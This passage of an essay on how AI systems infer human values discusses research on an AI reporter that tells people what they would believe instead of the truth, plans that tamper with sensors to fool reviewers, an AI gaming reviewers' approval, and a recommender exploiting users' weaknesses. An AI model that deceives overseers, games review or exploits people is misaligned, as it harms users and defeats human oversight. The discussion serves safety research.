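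Designers could try to impose a separation between beliefs and values by training a model with a part labelled for each. Steiner argues that if the model assumes people are rational, it has to treat driving without a seatbelt as something they value. If it allows for laziness and error, it may predict people well while using the labelled parts for something else. This happened with Shah and colleagues' learned planner, where the version that predicted behaviour best inferred almost worthless rewards.

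### Reporting what is true or what people would say

Developers could train the predictor to answer questions about what it knows, instead of searching it for values. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how this could fail. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show under each plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look perfect. A predictor that gets those videos right must represent the tampering internally.

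The developers therefore add a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

- The direct translator finds the facts in the predictor's internal state and puts them into human terms.
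- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly if the people who wrote the answers made no mistakes. They differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the developers need the truth. If people did make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if 2% of the training answers are wrong, the simulator can still match every training answer, while the translator matches only 98%.

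The same thing can happen if developers ask about people instead of diamonds. Suppose they train an AI to say what someone wants, using raters' judgements as the correct answers. Raters who look at the office worker's trips would probably say the worker prefers the lift. A reporter that simulates the raters would repeat this, even if the predictor's internal state contained good evidence of a habit. The developers would have deleted the built-in Q and trained the AI to use the raters' Q instead. A better model of people makes this outcome easier to reach, because simulating raters requires predicting how people judge. Wentworth's scenario also requires feedback that is too noisy for the AI to model, and a better model of people makes that less likely.

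Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or a reporter that answers honestly. Developers may be able to tell the two apart on questions whose answers they can check later, such as whether a diamond is real. But nobody has a verified answer about what the office worker values.

### How well do language models know people?

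In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 on choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but many people take the $5. The researchers asked the models what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people.

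When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61, and the best model's at 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed the rule less closely but didn't predict people any better. When asked about monkeys instead of people, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people do.

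Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite task, inferring preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing a sweet over two others is better evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Its correlation with a ranking calculated from the Boltzmann formula by Bayes' rule was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for people's ranking.

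So the models had apparently learned how people interpret one another better than how people behave. A designer who followed the proposal, deleting the Boltzmann formula and asking GPT-4o to interpret these choices instead, would have got nearly the same answers. But the test was abstract and nothing in it hinted at a mistake, whereas in the café case the opening hours, if available to a language model, are grounds for inferring one. When the results involved electric shocks instead of sweets, people followed the formula less closely, and the correlation between GPT-4o's answers and theirs fell to 0.87.

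Many later studies ask a model to play a person instead of predicting one, and they mostly find that the model is also too rational in this role. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat experiments on business decisions. When forecasting in stable conditions, the models overreacted to random changes, but less than people did. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that frontier reasoning models choose between gambles almost as a rational maximiser of average payoff would.

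In November 2026, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona published a broader comparison, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, which tested eight language models and ten "decision models". Decision models return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one test, the models took on the profiles of 1,000 American households and answered a question about how an unexpected change in earnings would affect their spending. All but two of the language models matched the distribution of real answers less well than a uniform guess across the seven options. The four leading decision models did better than every language model.

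Another test used real applicants for a call-centre job, who chose between a standard schedule and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap grew, the share of applicants choosing the better-paid job rose gradually, whereas the language models switched abruptly, as a person with a very high β would. Between 25% and 30% of the applicants seemed to choose at random because they weren't paying attention, but nearly all the models almost never chose at random. An assistant that learned about people from these models would expect people to be attentive and consistent, so it would probably treat a careless click as stronger evidence of someone's preferences than it is.

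Language models do better at predicting averages. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate American participants in 70 survey experiments and compared the results with 469 real effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies still unpublished when its training data ended. But it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Knowing how a change of wording affects Americans on average helps set prior probabilities, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular person's choice was a mistake.

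Training on human choices makes a model better at predicting people. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On completely new studies, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that *Centaur*, the model trained on psychology experiments, also reproduces variation between people. In a task where some participants plan ahead and others repeat whatever worked last time, Centaur's simulated participants split into the same two groups in similar proportions.

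Critics have looked for ways in which Centaur behaves unlike a person. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Bowers's team could also prompt it to react in one millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) question whether it understands its instructions. In one of their tests, described in the news article *This AI knew answers but didn't understand questions*, they replaced the task description with "Please choose option A", but Centaur kept giving the correct answers to the original task.

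The instruction test is the strongest evidence against reading values from such a model. Q is useful only if its predictions change when the person's goal changes, and in this test Centaur's did not. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Such a model is enough to predict the next answer in a familiar experiment, but an assistant has to interpret people in situations it has helped create.

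### Assistants trained with different human models

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested how a better human model affects an assistant. They built an assistance game in Minecraft, a block-building computer game. A person tries to build a particular house, and an AI that hasn't seen the plan helps them. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

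The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they compared eight human models. Two learned to build the house as efficiently as possible, and one of these included some randomness, which made it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. The other three combined imitation with planning, so they favoured actions that were both useful and typical of people. The table shows the best imitation model and the best combined model.

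| Human model | Error in predicting a person building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The rational models predicted people very badly and built much too fast. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it was building about half as fast as real people. The combined models predicted the next action slightly less well, but they worked at a realistic pace and seemed to produce the best assistants. Choosing the human model that best predicted the next action would therefore have been a mistake here.

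With the combined model as its partner, the assistant built 26% of the house, and the simulated person needed 179 building actions instead of 245. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one block from a wall the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the others.

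This is good evidence that a learned human model can replace the Boltzmann formula, but it doesn't show that P can work without Q. The people in the recordings could see the plan of the house, and the researchers gave the human model the same plan. The model could therefore learn how people act when their goal is known, as in the Lunar Lander experiments with imagined physics. The plan also determined which blocks were mistakes. The researchers then froze the human model and trained the assistant with it. The assistant therefore still relies on a fixed human model, though one learned from data instead of written by designers, and learning it requires tasks where the goal is known.

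### Asking a language model what people want

For tasks without a plan of the house, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using language models in two roles. One would play a person with a task, such as getting a piece of code to work, and the assistant would have to find out what the task was. Another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person, because the second model would judge its work against the task description.

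The judge protects against one kind of error, but the simulated person brings back another if language models play people as attentive and rational. The assistant will then learn to expect users who know when the café closes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train the simulated person on real conversations, which would help to the extent that those conversations show what the users were trying to do.

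Developers already use AI judgements in place of many human ones. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, a language model picks which of two answers better follows a given principle, and developers train a reward model on these choices. This reduces the effect of tired or hurried raters, and people can read and debate the principles. But a principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" doesn't settle whether to help the office worker take the lift or keep to the stairs. The language model has to settle that using its own learned model of people, and the reward model learns from its choices as it would from a human rater's.

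The evidence is mixed on how steady such judgements are. In the spending survey, Saxena and colleagues found that their comparison held up under small changes in wording. But they also cite work showing that the effect of giving a model a persona can depend on exactly how the prompt describes the persona. Another study they cite gave Jev, one of the leading decision models, a standard values questionnaire and found that it defaults to American values. The test of 20 AI systems as legal judges suggests that an AI's verdict can also depend on who argues the case.

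A judge that gives the same answer every time isn't necessarily right either. In the call-centre test, the language models were more consistent than the applicants, and this consistency made them poor models of the applicants. A judge that always attributes the same motive to the office worker would be just as consistent, but could be wrong about half the workers it assessed.

Asking a language model directly what someone wants is still better than using a bare formula in many everyday cases, because the model can take account of opening hours, regrets and things the person said last week. Its answer is best treated as evidence about what the person wants. If developers reward the AI for matching that answer, Dragan's distinction between what a model knows and what its training rewards applies again.

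### Is it dangerous for an AI to know this much about people?

Some researchers would prefer AI systems to have no detailed model of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a city's transport system, which people then examine and approve. Their approval is independent evidence that the design is good if the AI worked without a model of people. But if the AI used a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than the passengers.

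Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 82% of the time. If the AI knows the reviewers well enough to get 90% of its bad designs approved too, an approved design is good only half the time, the same as before review, so approval is no evidence that a design is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models has drawbacks. Many useful tasks require some knowledge of what people want, and almost any data that people produce contains information about them. They argue for more research into systems that can do valuable work without such models, but don't claim that every system could.

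*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) makes a narrower argument about which facts about people are dangerous for an AI to know. An AI that has its own goal and needs people's cooperation has to offer them something they want if it knows only their values, but has to exploit their weaknesses if it knows only those. The danger is present even if the developers mean well, because they will probably improve the AI's account of human values by trial and error, and the AI may become powerful while that account is still wrong.

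They illustrate this with a simulated video service. Each day, the system picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the user's preferences, and five describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. The chance that the user finishes the video is

exp(−(mismatch with preferences)² − (mismatch with weaknesses)²)

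Only the match with preferences benefits the user. A finished video is worth 10 − 100 × (mismatch with preferences)², and doing something else is worth 0.

Suppose one video has a squared mismatch of 0.2 with the user's preferences and 0.1 with their weaknesses. The user has an exp(−0.3), or 74%, chance of finishing it, and it is worth −10 to them. A second video has a squared mismatch of 0.05 with their preferences and 0.5 with their weaknesses. They have a 58% chance of finishing it, and it is worth +5. A system that maximises finished videos picks the first, which leaves the user worse off.

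Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users. Users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a system that was given both their preferences and their weaknesses, and lost about 2.4 points on average. They finished only 46% of the videos from a system that always chose what suited their preferences best, but gained about 3 points. Among the systems designed to get users to finish videos, the one initially given only preferences did the least harm and the one initially given only weaknesses did the most. As these two learned from what users watched, they came to behave like the system that was given preferences and weaknesses from the start.

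The ranking follows fairly directly from the assumptions that preferences and weaknesses equally influence what the user watches and that only preferences count towards the user's benefit. The simulation shows more clearly how much the system's goal matters. Every system that tried to get videos finished left users worse off, including the one that started with only their preferences, while the system that aimed at their preferences left them better off. Withholding knowledge of users' weaknesses from a system with a bad goal only delays the harm, because the system learns about them anyway.

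That delay could still be valuable if it gave people time to correct the goal. But it is hard to arrange for a language model, because its training text already describes many human weaknesses. AI systems can also use such knowledge without being told to. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put language models in a simulated market where traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60. When all the traders were the same frontier model, they settled on the correct price. When frontier models traded alongside models that followed trends, they began following trends too. Some made higher profits at the others' expense, and this could make prices less stable. No humans traded in this experiment, but it shows that a system can act rationally and still adapt to the irrationality of others.

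Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, recommends giving AI systems preferences already labelled as preferences. The AI would then not have to deduce values from behaviour, so nobody would need to teach it about biases. But the labellers would have to decide which choices were mistakes, so the labels would depend on their model of people instead of one built into the AI. If the labellers misread the office worker, the AI will too, and it will have no knowledge of habits that it could use to question the label.

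Owain Evans takes nearly the opposite view. According to the Future of Life Institute, he suggests that people will want AI systems that can reason through human decisions better than people can. Reasoning about human decisions seems hard for an assistant to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant's advice makes good sense for a system that designs turbine blades, which can probably do without a model of people. But an assistant that has never learned that people misremember closing times will see someone at a locked café door, assume they came for the walk, and plan them a longer one.
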